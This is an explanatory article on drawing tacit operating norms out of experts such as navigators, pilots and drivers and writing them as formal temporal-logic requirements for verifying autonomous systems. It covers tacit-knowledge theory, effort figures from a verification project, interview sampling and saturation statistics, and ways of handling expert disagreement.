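# Eliciting tacit expert knowledge as formal requirements for verifying autonomous systems

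## What tacit operating norms are and why verification needs them

People who fly aircraft, navigate ships, drive cars or control air traffic follow operating norms, which are shared standards for how to do the work. Regulations and manuals set out some of these norms. Others are tacit. Experts, the people who do the work with recognised skill, follow them in practice, but many have never had a reason to put them into words. When an autonomous system such as a crewless ship takes over the work, or shares it with people, its developers and regulators want evidence that it follows the same norms. Computers can supply much of that evidence, but only for norms that someone has first drawn out of the experts and stated exactly. Researchers call this drawing out elicitation, and the analyst is the person who does it and then writes the results as testable statements.

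Ships' duty to keep a safe speed is a typical case. Rule 6 of the international collision regulations, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to travel at a speed that lets it avoid a collision and stop "within a distance appropriate to the prevailing circumstances and conditions". The rule lists factors for the navigator to weigh rather than setting a number. Six apply to every vessel, including visibility, traffic density, stopping distance and water depth, and six more apply to vessels with working radar.

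Suppose a programmer has a complete second-by-second log of a ship's position, speed, visibility and radar contacts, and it shows the ship doing 12 knots in thin fog with four fishing boats nearby. The programmer still can't determine whether that speed was safe, because Rule 6 gives no weights or thresholds for its factors. The list is also open, since the twelve factors are only "among those taken into account", so a court could reasonably add a thirteenth. Two programmers could write different tests from the same text without either misreading it. Navigators nevertheless choose a speed on every watch, and their own account of how they do it is the natural place to look for what the rule leaves out. The regulations also support looking there, since Rule 2 holds owner, master and crew to any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, and Rule 8 refers to "good seamanship",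 but they define neither term.

Aviation and road rules rely on human skill in similar ways. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) quotes a US regulation under which a pilot must be able to counteract failures of an automatic flight system "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". Many British country roads have a default speed limit, but drivers have to choose a lower speed to suit the road, the weather and other road users (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021, *Code, Culture, and Concrete*). In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) consider rules that refer to an operator of a certain level of skill, and judge that engineers cannot currently formalise them.

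### Requirements, verification and validation

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or avoid. A formal requirement is written in a language with exact meaning, so a program can check whether recorded or modelled behaviour meets it. Verification is checking that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that those requirements are the right ones.

A project can succeed at verification and still fail at validation. Suppose the only stated requirement for a crewless ship is that it never touches another vessel. A ship that never leaves its berth meets this requirement, and so does one that passes ten metres from a yacht at 20 knots, which any navigator would condemn. A proof that either ship meets the requirement would be sound, but it wouldn't address the navigator's objection, because nobody wrote down how close the ship may pass to other vessels.

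Sogokon and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which Webster and co-workers set out to show that the control system of an uncrewed aircraft obeys the British Rules of the Air. Webster's team formalised three short passages from the roughly 15,000 words of rules, including the duty of two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. They then ran a model checker, a program that searches the states a model can reach for a violation. Sogokon and colleagues stress that the value of the result depends on whether the formulas carry the intended meaning of the English and whether the model resembles the real aircraft. The result is also limited to the three passages that the team formalised.

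Ambiguity in a requirement can do as much damage as an omission. Brat and colleagues verified the flight-control software of a simulated airliner, and one of their requirements was that the guidance system be capable of climbing at a defined rate, "to be limited by minimum and maximum engine performance and airspeeds". This could mean that the system must always climb on command, with engine performance capping the rate, or that it need only climb when the engines can deliver the commanded rate. If the pilot commands a steeper climb than the engines allow, software that ignores the command violates the first reading but satisfies the second. A proof tool could not have chosen between them. The team took such cases to its aviation expert and adopted the first, stricter reading.

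In the same project, the team also had to refine one requirement because it conflicted with another and with an assumption nobody had thought to state. The assumption was that the altitude control and the flight-path control are never active at the same time. Formal analysis helped expose this omission because the requirements were inconsistent without the assumption. An omission that causes no such conflict can go undetected however many properties the team proves.

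### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting but does not, or cannot readily, put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the argument at more length. Its main example is a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to explain how.

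Polanyi's explanation is based on the difference between attending to a thing and relying on it. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on dozens of small muscular adjustments, which she is aware of only through their result. Polanyi calls the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary, and argues that a person cannot have both of the same thing at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. An interviewer who asks the navigator "What exactly do you look at when you decide to slow down?" is asking her to attend to something she normally only relies on. She may well answer, but Polanyi warns that a skilled person can hold "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how the skill works and still exercise it successfully.

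Some experiments support this. In studies that Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, yet when asked which syllables preceded a shock, they named the wrong ones. This laboratory task is very different from work on a ship's bridge, and Polanyi concedes that such studies cover only a narrow part of the subject, but they show that a gap between what people do and what they report can exist and be measured.

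They also suggest that tacit knowledge need not stay tacit, since the experimenters knew the rule. Polanyi agrees that turning attention to the particulars makes a skill less tacit, and that studies of a performer's movements can identify some of its elements. But he denies that a list of elements is ever equivalent to the skill, because the learner must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

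This last point is less of a problem for verification, because a formal requirement only has to distinguish riding a bicycle from falling off, which is much easier to define than how to ride. But recognising good work can also be tacit. Polanyi's other main example is recognising faces. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and they treated the result as only one clue among others. If an experienced captain recognises a badly handled ship the way a witness recognises a face, a list of criteria may leave out whatever the captain is responding to.

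In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which offers a way to tell the hopeful cases from the hard ones.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but hasn't been. Someone may be keeping it secret, or the person who knows it may not realize that the listener needs it. Collins studied scientists learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and much of what they could learn only through contact with other builders was of this kind. The airliner software's unstated assumption about its two controls looks like another example. People can make relational knowledge explicit fairly easily, a bit at a time, once the right question comes up.

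Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can in principle explain this knowledge too, even if the cyclist cannot. In practice, this suggests measuring the skill rather than interviewing people about it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by being members. According to Collins, riding a bicycle in traffic needs collective as well as somatic knowledge, because the rider has to understand what other road users will take as normal, rude or threatening. He says nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there, though he does not rule out that some future genius will manage it. In his bakery example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but the judgement of how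 much variation in the loaf is acceptable remains collective.

Safe speed seems to divide along similar lines. An engineer can use physics to calculate the stopping distance of a given ship in a given sea. The margin a ship should leave around a small yacht is closer to the baker's tolerance, since seafarers settle it among themselves and could come to settle it differently. An analyst can still write down what experts in certain waters accept today, but that record may go out of date, and it may give the wrong answer in a situation that none of those experts had in mind. The analyst also cannot sort the knowledge into kinds beforehand by asking about it. Collins observes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so a navigator who says "you just know" might be relying on a fact she would happily state if asked, or on something she could never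 state.

Stephen Turner rejects the collective category. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he argues that it rests on an old philosophical confusion between what logic requires people to presuppose and what groups of people in fact share. He would replace it with an account of how individuals come to understand one another through social interaction. If Turner is right, there is no single shared standard behind the experts' judgements for the analyst to capture, and competent experts should be expected to disagree. That would change how an analyst interprets a split panel, but it would not make the norm any easier to write.

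Even if an autonomous system could learn seamanship without a written norm, from examples as a cadet does, its developers would still have to show that it had learned the right thing. For that they need either a stated requirement or a human judge. Such learning might be possible. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that neural networks may be able to keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet.

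### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety specialists distinguish work as done, meaning what people do, from work as imagined, meaning what rules, managers or the workers themselves say is done. The difference becomes visible when staff "work to rule" in a dispute. Tennant and colleagues recount that when staff follow their contracts to the letter, they reveal how much the organisation depends on informal practice.

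Tennant and colleagues quote an interview in which a computer scientist at a self-driving car company asked how anyone could formalise "all the unwritten rules of the road". For example, drivers with the right of way let others join a stream of traffic. Speed limits are clear on paper, but their enforcement varies widely. A car that followed only the written rules could be a nuisance while obeying the law, because it would never give way unless legally required to.

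An operating norm is a standard, so it can differ both from the rule book and from average behaviour. Work as done therefore can't simply be taken as the truth, or work as imagined dismissed as fiction. Many drivers speed, for example, but no regulator wants a self-driving car to do the same. Recordings of real traffic can show an analyst that drivers depart from a rule, but she has to ask good drivers whether they would defend the departure as sensible or admit that it is a lapse. Their answers are themselves partly work as imagined, for the reasons Polanyi gave. Interviews and observation each correct a weakness in the other, so relying on one alone is risky.

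### Writing about time

Most operating norms concern the order and timing of events: slow down before the fog bank, keep clear until the other ship is past. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements of this type. Its basic pieces are predicates, true-or-false statements about the situation such as "visibility is below half a nautical mile". Operators then fix when a predicate has to hold:

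- always p, written □p: p holds now and at every later moment;
- eventually p, written ◇p: p holds now or at some later moment;
- p until q, written p U q: q holds sooner or later, and p holds at every moment before that.

Some versions of the logic, which Sogokon and colleagues describe under the names metric and signal temporal logic, add time bounds. With time in seconds, ◇[0,30] p means that p holds at some moment within the next 30 seconds. A first attempt at one small part of safe speed, with figures chosen purely for illustration, might be:

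□ (visibility < 0.5 → ◇[0,300] speed ≤ 8)

This formula means that at all times, if visibility is below half a nautical mile, the ship's speed is 8 knots or less at some moment within the next 300 seconds. If fog cuts visibility below that limit at 10:00, a ship that slows to 8 knots by 10:04 and stays there meets the requirement, while one that first reaches 8 knots at 10:06 breaks it. A program can check this from the log alone, which was impossible with Rule 6.

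The formula also accepts a ship that slows to 8 knots for one second every four minutes and runs at 14 knots in between. The rule was meant to make ships slow down in fog, so the formula is exact but wrong, and only validation will catch the error. Analysts who find the symbols awkward can write in a structured requirement language, a restricted form of English that software translates into formulas, but requirements written this way can contain the same loophole.

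Researchers in this field usually state the properties under test in temporal logic. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 90 used temporal logic and another 21 used a probabilistic version.

### Where the effort goes

Brat and colleagues published one of the few detailed accounts of how much verification work goes into getting the requirements. They worked on the guidance and control software of NASA's Transport Class Model, a simulation of a twin-engine airliner. The software came with no written requirements, so NASA specialists selected relevant federal regulations, and the team used Boeing 737 training material to turn 88 fairly general requirements into 20 properties specific enough to check. The approximate effort, in person-months, was as follows:

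| Activity | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Eliciting the properties | 0.25 |
| Formalising them against the model | 0.50 |
| Stating assumptions about the physics | 0.50 |
| Breaking proofs into parts by hand | 0.25 |
| Automated verification | 0.20 |
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Producing a safety case | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.20 |

Brat and colleagues write that eliciting the properties, formalising them and creating the physical assumptions took "most of our time", but by their own figures this work took 1.25 of 3.20 person-months, or 39%. The share rises to 57%, which fits their description, if one leaves out the tools and the safety case. Automated verification took 0.20 person-months, about 6% of the total, so the team spent roughly six hours working out what to prove for every hour of proving it. The model checker took an average of two seconds on each of the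 easier properties. It could not verify others within a five-hour limit until the team broke them into smaller parts by hand.

These figures date from 2015 and describe a single project, whose team was also learning how to do the job. They are even weaker evidence of the effort needed to elicit tacit knowledge, because the team worked mainly from regulations and training manuals, which describe work as imagined, and included an aviation expert. Elicitation took only a quarter of a person-month, hardly more than verification. It would probably take much more effort in a project that had to recruit navigators, interview them and reconcile their answers, but we can't estimate how much from the airliner study.

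Other specialists have reached a similar view without measuring it. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a US workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements for new kinds of autonomous system "a significant bottleneck for verification". Five years later, Azaiez and colleagues cited a classification that groups the field's grand challenges into models, tools, and requirements and specifications. This is a weaker statement because it does not rank requirements above the other two, but it does suggest that the problem had not gone away.

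### From expert to verdict

The analyst first chooses experts and learns how they act and judge by interviewing them, watching them and giving them cases to assess. This yields a norm in ordinary words, for instance that a ship slows down promptly when fog closes in near fishing boats. The analyst turns "fog", "near" and "promptly" into predicates and time bounds, writes the formal requirement, and checks that the full set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy them all together in every situation they allow for. The experts then review example voyages that the requirement accepts or rejects, and the analyst rewrites the requirement where they disagree with the result. After that, a model checker can test a model of the ship against the requirement. Alternatively, a monitor, which is a program that reads the ship's behaviour, can check whether a simulated or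 real voyage met the requirement and calculate by how much, as a robustness value. For some norms, this process will not produce a formula that the experts trust, and the experts will have to give the verdict themselves.

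## Choosing the experts, and how many to ask

Who counts as an expert depends on the norm. Licences and years of service are easy to check, but they are indirect signs of skill, and skill in one setting may not carry over to another. A captain with thirty years on ocean routes may know little about how ferries give way to one another in a crowded harbour. It helps to write down the norm's setting first (the vessels, waters and weather) and then look for people who work in it now.

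A study can easily recruit experts in a neighbouring subject rather than in the task itself. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles about everyday driving dilemmas. In their main case, a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The team chose the specialists for their publications, affiliations and work on automated vehicles, not for how well they drove or whether they cycled. The answers show what people who build and study such cars want from them, which is only indirect evidence of how skilled drivers pass a cyclist.

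Some teams screen experts more closely. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked whether methods for explaining an AI model's decisions can help certify it. They graded each interviewee's expertise in AI and in certification separately, and left out two of their 17 interviews because the interviewee knew too little about one of these fields.

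### Norms in which the public has a say

When a norm determines what outsiders have to put up with, the analyst needs to ask them as well as the experts. A navigator is the right person to ask how quickly a ship can stop. But the analyst should also ask people in yachts how close the ship may pass, because they may be frightened by a pass that the navigator knows to be safe.

Respondents' answers can depend on the role they imagine themselves in. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 116 online workers in the US and Canada about a self-driving golf cart that carries passengers through a shopping mall or airport terminal. It randomly assigned each participant to imagine being a pedestrian or a passenger. One sketch showed the cart stuck behind a pedestrian, with other walkers on one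 side and pylons on the other. Most people in the pedestrian role said they would step aside, while most in the passenger role wanted the cart to stay behind until it had room to overtake.

The two groups answered slightly different questions, since the pedestrians chose their own reaction and the passengers said what they expected of others. Seven pedestrians who would step aside said that being followed made them uncomfortable or anxious, and six mentioned the risk of being hit. Only two said that the cart had right of way. An analyst who counted the choices and ignored the reasons might write "pedestrians make way for the cart", and so treat a reaction made out of fear as a norm. Eleven passengers wrote that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. Both groups were responding to sketches seen from above, and Golchoubian and colleagues accept that a real cart might produce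 different answers.

### Ways of choosing a sample

A convenience sample consists of the people who are easiest to reach, such as the officers of a ferry company that has offered to help. In a purposive sample, the analyst picks people for what they are likely to know. In a snowball sample, each interviewee suggests others to interview. In a stratified sample, the analyst divides the profession into groups, such as ferry, tanker and fishing crews, and recruits a fixed number from each. Projects often mix these methods. Suryana and colleagues started with a purposive sample from their own professional networks and then followed up referrals.

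Snowball sampling suits an analyst who doesn't yet know who is in the trade, but people tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who may well think as they do. Stratified sampling avoids this if the analyst already knows which groups matter. In *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, Van Rijnsoever (2017) recommends that researchers treat any source with unique information as a group of one and make sure to include it. The only pilot who takes ships through a particular strait would be one example.

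A convenience sample from one employer can make the company manual look like the norm for the trade, and a sample from one region can do the same with local law. In the cyclist study, a British safety consultant expected the car to overtake because British law allows it when the cyclist is riding below 10 miles per hour, while two other specialists assumed the law forbade it. Purposive samples can reproduce the analyst's own views. Fresz and colleagues recruited their 15 remaining interviewees through personal networks, and all 15 considered transparency or explainability important for developing AI safely. The researchers remark that this "was to be expected", because everyone they had asked was known to work on the topic.

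Choosing groups carefully does not remove every bias. People who left the sea after an accident, or because they thought the usual speeds reckless, are not on any current crew list. The navigators who remain may think a habit is safe when they have only been lucky. Volunteers may have more time than their colleagues, or stronger opinions. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 specialists in seven countries, but their table of the 18 who took part lists only four of those countries. A random sample is also likely to miss women in a trade that has few of them. If 2% of navigators are women, a random eight will include none 85% of the time, so an analyst who wants to know whether women in the trade work differently has to recruit them deliberately.

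One person can make a large difference to the result. Only one of the 18 specialists said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that person was the only one who specialised in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. Several others said that it should overtake. The interview asked what would happen, and people volunteered their views on what should, so these counts aren't a vote. But if the team had interviewed a random eight of the 18, there would have been a 56% chance (10/18) of missing the legal specialist, and then nobody would have said outright that the car should obey the line.

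### The chance of hearing a norm

Suppose that a share p of all experts would mention a certain norm in an interview, and that the analyst interviews n of them, chosen independently and at random. Each interview misses the norm with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one expert mentions it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Asking eight experts is realistic, since one study of safe speed for autonomous ships relied on eight navigators, and a study of a dressing robot used only one expert.

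| Share who would mention the norm | Chance of hearing it in 8 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 14 |
| 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |

These figures are for a single norm. Suppose there are ten norms, each of which 10% of experts would mention, independently of the others. The chance of hearing all ten in 29 interviews is 0.953^10, or about 62%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 51 interviews.

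A single mention might also be a slip or a personal quirk, so van Rijnsoever suggests aiming to hear each point more than once. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) cites a calculation by Fugard and Potts that 29 interviews give an 80% chance of hearing a theme with a prevalence of 10% at least twice.

The share p counts only the experts from whom the analyst would learn the norm, not everyone who follows it. As van Rijnsoever explains, a source must hold the information, be willing and able to reveal it, and meet a researcher who recognises it. If 60% of navigators follow a norm, a quarter of those would bring it up, and the analyst notices it two times out of three, then p is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.67, or about 10%. If better questions doubled the share who bring it up, p would rise to 20% and the number of interviews needed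 would fall from 29 to 14. Improving the questions is often easier than finding 15 more navigators.

Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, found a similar effect in real data. They reanalysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, holidays or the qualities of a good team leader. They called an item salient if at least 20% of the first 20 people named it. Ten complete lists typically captured 95% of the salient items. When the lists were cut to each person's first three answers, ten captured 53% and 20 captured 68%. Listing fruits is much easier than explaining seamanship, so the percentages won't carry over, but it is reasonable to expect a few thorough interviews to work better than twice as many hasty ones.

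Guest and colleagues object to using such formulas to decide when a study has done enough interviews. Most interview studies don't use random samples, and nobody knows p for a norm that nobody has mentioned. These are good reasons not to treat "29 interviews" as a guarantee. The formula is still useful for planning a study and for estimating how easily a finished one could have missed a norm.

The same calculation can also show when stratifying the sample helps. Suppose tug masters make up an eighth of all navigators, and 80% of them, but nobody else, would mention a certain norm. Overall p is 10%, so eight random interviews have a 57% chance of uncovering the norm. If the trade divides into eight equal-sized branches, including tugs, holding one interview in each raises that chance to 80%.

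### What eight experts who agree can show

Suppose all eight experts agree that a ship should slow down in a given situation. If a share q of the trade disagrees, a random sample of eight will contain no dissenter with probability (1 − q)^8, which falls to 5% when q is about 31%. So even if the eight were chosen at random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 31% of the trade disagrees.

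Experts who trained together are also not eight separate pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If n people come in groups of m, and the answers of two people in the same group have correlation r, the effective size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

For eight experts, four from each of two employers, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of experts is 8 / 2.5 = 3.2. As a rough approximation, using 3.2 in the previous calculation raises the possible share of dissenters from 31% to about 61%, so all eight experts could agree while most of the trade disagreed with them.

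Interviewing more people at the same two companies barely helps. Twenty experts, ten from each company, have an effective sample size of 3.6, and interviewing more of their colleagues can't raise it above 4. Eight experts from eight unconnected employers would have an effective sample size of 8.

Interviewing more experts doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. Ships tend to vibrate more in shallow water. Suppose every navigator uses this as a cue to slow down, but without attending to it, so none of them mentions it. Then no number of interviews will reveal the cue. Even if one navigator in a thousand would mention it, a hundred interviews would have less than a 10% chance of turning it up. The experts can also agree on a false account of what they do, and each new interview will then seem to confirm it. In these cases the analyst needs a different method, such as watching the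 navigators at work.

### What studies of saturation have found

Interviewers usually stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that tested when this happens. Most of the studies with real interview data reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. In an early study of 60 interviews with women in West Africa, Guest and co-workers found that about 90% of the themes had appeared by the twelfth interview.

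A dozen navigators may not be enough, because these studies cover a narrow range. Of the 16 articles that Hennink and Kaiser analysed in detail, 14 were about health, and 18 of the 22 data sets came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease. Research that compared several countries needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes that cut across them. Navigators are probably more varied than patients with the same disease, though those who work a single ferry route might be similarly uniform.

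"Saturation" can also mean finding 90% of the themes or finding all of them, which can take many more interviews. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed five studies of patients and doctors with 30 to 70 interviews each. They counted codes, the labels researchers attach to distinct points in a transcript. The studies reached 90% of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code appeared at interview 30 in one study and at interview 67 in another. In every study, the last new code came at or near the end, so more interviews would probably have produced more codes.

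Squire and colleagues consider 90% a sensible target, and for many purposes it is. Weller and colleagues similarly advise researchers to look for the most salient ideas rather than all of them. Following this advice is riskier in verification, because a point that only one navigator raises may be trivial or may come from the one person who has lost steering in a busy channel. How often experts mention a norm doesn't show how much harm a ship could do by breaking it, so the analyst has to judge rare items one at a time.

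Saturation can even be a sign of poor interviewing. With complete lists, Weller and colleagues estimated that it would take a median of 75 people to reach saturation, the point where each new person adds less than one new item. With only three answers per person, the median fell to 16 because people had said less.

Some common ways of reporting saturation make it look more certain than it is. If an analyst conducts 20 interviews and reports that 90% of the themes had appeared by the twelfth, the other 10% includes only themes from the last eight interviews, not any that further interviews might have revealed. Guest and colleagues point out that any finished data set reaches 100% by this measure. They propose comparing the number of new themes with the number found in the first few interviews. For example, if the first five interviews yield 40 themes and the next two add two more, the rate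 of new information is 2/40, or 5%, and the analyst can decide whether that is low enough to stop.

*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* attributes another rule to Francis and co-workers, which is to set the size of a first batch of interviews and then continue until a set number in a row add nothing new (for example, ten interviews and then three in a row). They also recommend publishing a graph of how the themes accumulated, for transparency. Even so, 13 independent interviews have a 25% chance of missing a norm that 10% of experts would mention.

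Finally, learning what a norm requires can take more interviews than learning that it exists. In a study of patients in HIV care that Hennink and Kaiser include, nine interviews were enough to identify 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand the issues fully. This difference could matter even more for formal requirements. An analyst may hear "slow down in fog" in the first interview and still not know, many interviews later, how thick the fog must be and how soon the ship must slow.

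### Testing for one shared norm

When experts disagree, the analyst has to find out whether they apply one shared norm imperfectly or hold different norms. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus analysis for a similar problem, estimating what a community believes when the researcher doesn't know the answers. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* lists the method's three assumptions: there is one common truth, people answer independently of one another, and all the questions are on the same topic.

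Suppose navigators answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, each describing a situation and asking whether the ship should slow down. In the simplest version of the model, each navigator knows the shared answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses. A navigator with D = 0.8 gives the shared answer 90% of the time, because half of the guesses are also right. One with D = 0.6 gives it 80% of the time. These two will match on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions. Two people who only guessed would match on 50%. Rescaling so that pure guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, which is the product of the two competences, 0.8 × 0.6.

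The analyst can therefore work backwards from agreement to competence. The agreement between each pair of navigators is observable and, if the model is right, equals the product of their competences. With three or more navigators, a program can solve for each one's competence without being given the correct answers. It then estimates the shared answers by giving more weight to the more competent navigators.

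To test whether the experts share a single norm, the program puts the agreement between each pair of experts into a table and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying factor explains. If everyone draws on one norm, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second. Researchers usually require a ratio of at least 3 to 1.

For example, if four ferry navigators and four tanker navigators have a rescaled agreement of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, the first two eigenvalues are 2.8 and 2.0. Their ratio is 1.4, so the test rejects a single norm. If the agreement between the groups is 0.4 instead, the eigenvalues are 4.0 and 0.8, and the ratio of 5 passes easily. The two groups still agree less with each other than among themselves, though, and they might differ on the situations that matter most. Comparing their answers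 question by question is therefore useful even after a pass.

Researchers also look at individual competence scores. *Physician professionalism*, which compares how generations of doctors define professional conduct, treats negative scores as a sign of a subgroup and accepts them for fewer than 5% of people in each generation. The study needed at least 28 people per generation to reach 95% validity with an average competence of 0.5, far more than most projects that interview experts can recruit. Organisations have used the method too, and *What makes partnerships work?* mentions studies that used it to find "operational subcultures". Safety norms could well differ between such subcultures, for instance between a company's day and night crews.

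The method's main weakness for this purpose is that it defines competence as agreement with the group. If all the navigators share a mistake, it will raise their scores. Colleagues who learned from the same handbook will also agree, which violates the independence assumption and makes the consensus look stronger than it is. In a larger study of the cyclist dilemma, a lone lawyer might score low despite being the only participant who got the law right, so a low score is a reason to talk to someone again rather than ignore them.

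### Delphi and structured expert judgement

Consensus analysis measures the agreement experts already have, whereas the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, gives them a chance to reach agreement. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior officer to contradict a famous captain. Sharing reasons can also settle disagreements that come from missing information. If one navigator assumed the yacht in the example had an engine and another assumed it didn't, they may agree in the second round.

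Experts may also move towards the majority simply because it is the majority. The final answers alone can't show which of these happened, so the analyst should keep the first-round answers and ask experts why they changed their minds. After the first round the experts are no longer independent, so the earlier calculation for eight unanimous experts doesn't apply to a final round.

Delphi studies often summarise agreement with the median and the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the answers. In *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles*, De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues (2024) used the same measures for a single questionnaire on car cybersecurity, completed by 11 of the 22 experts they approached. On a five-point scale, one threat had a median of 5 and an interquartile range of 1, which they describe as strong consensus. However, seven answers of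 5, two of 4 and two of 1 would give the same median and range, even though two experts considered the threat negligible. With panels this small, an analyst can print all the answers.

Structured expert judgement is a family of methods for estimating uncertain quantities. In Roger Cooke's well-known version, experts also answer test questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each test question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. An expert is well calibrated if nine out of ten of these ranges contain the true value, and overconfident if only four out of ten do. The analyst then combines the experts' answers to the real questions, giving more weight to experts who are well calibrated and give narrow ranges.

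This works only for facts that someone could in principle measure, such as how far a loaded tanker travels before it stops, or how often yachts turn unexpectedly. There is no measured value for how much room a ship ought to leave a yacht, so experts can't be scored on that question.

### When to keep two norms

Averaging makes sense when experts hold the same norm and differ only in how precisely they state it. If ten navigators each name a visibility between 0.9 and 1.1 nautical miles at which they would slow down, a threshold of 1 nautical mile represents them fairly. If half say 0.5 and half say 2, the average of 1.25 matches neither group's norm.

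Sometimes the average of two norms is worse than either one. In the cyclist dilemma, the car can stay behind the cyclist or pass in the opposite lane. Squeezing past within the car's own lane is halfway between the two. Suryana and colleagues include this option in a later part of their questionnaire, as a case in which the car ignores the cyclist's wish to feel safe.

Before keeping two norms, the analyst should check that the experts disagree about the same case. The British consultant and the specialists who assumed a ban on overtaking had different laws in mind, so a single requirement with a predicate for the country might satisfy them all. Ferry and tanker crews may likewise differ only because their ships have different stopping distances. The analyst should also check apparent agreement, because a panel can agree on every principle and still give opposite verdicts on a concrete case.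 In the cyclist study, nearly everyone put safety first, but one specialist cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and another as a reason to overtake.

Norms that differ by role can often be met together. The golf cart's passengers wanted it to wait behind the pedestrian, and the pedestrians disliked having it close behind them. A cart that waits a few metres further back might satisfy both groups, although Golchoubian and colleagues did not test this. The analyst can write one requirement for each group and check whether the requirements are realisable together.

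If experts who understand the same case still disagree, more interviews will only measure the split more precisely. The analyst can write both norms as alternative requirements, record who holds each and why, and verify the system against both. If the ship satisfies both, nobody needs to settle the disagreement. If it satisfies only one, a regulator or another accountable body should choose between them, and the analyst shouldn't make that choice by quietly picking a number.

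## Interviewing experts about what they do

Interviews with experts work better when they focus on something particular, such as a real incident, a task in progress, a recording or a set of cases to compare. A general question such as "How do you deal with yachts?" tends to bring out what people tell cadets, or what the company manual prescribes. Researchers group many methods of this kind under the name cognitive task analysis, meaning the study of what experts notice, know and decide while they work.

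It helps to read the rule books and manuals before interviewing experts. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, where questions like "What is limestone?" would have wasted the experts' time. An analyst who knows the manual will also notice when an expert is reciting it.

### The semi-structured interview

In a semi-structured interview, the analyst brings a list of topics but can change their order and follow up on anything interesting. She usually moves from broad questions to narrow ones. *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation* used interviews to study how clinicians place a breathing tube in a patient's windpipe. The questions began with the goals of each step and went on to details, such as what the clinician sees or feels when the instrument is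 in the right position.

MNSI's *Local Rationality Questions Table*, a list of questions for interviews about health care, includes one way to find the parts of a task worth discussing. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which ones required assessment, decisions or problem solving. A navigator entering harbour in fog might name five steps and say that only two need judgement. The interviewer can then spend most of the interview on those two.

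Hoffman also gives a set of questions, called the knowledge audit, for eliciting examples rather than principles. The interviewer asks about times when the expert disagreed with what the equipment indicated, improvised, or noticed that something was wrong. These questions are good at bringing out exceptions, which people rarely mention when they describe their work in general.

A weather forecaster in one of Hoffman's projects explained that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots wouldn't be able to take off until after lunch. This rule has a threshold, a time and a consequence, so an analyst could formalise it almost as it stands, although Hoffman comments that nobody would allow such a rule into an official procedure.

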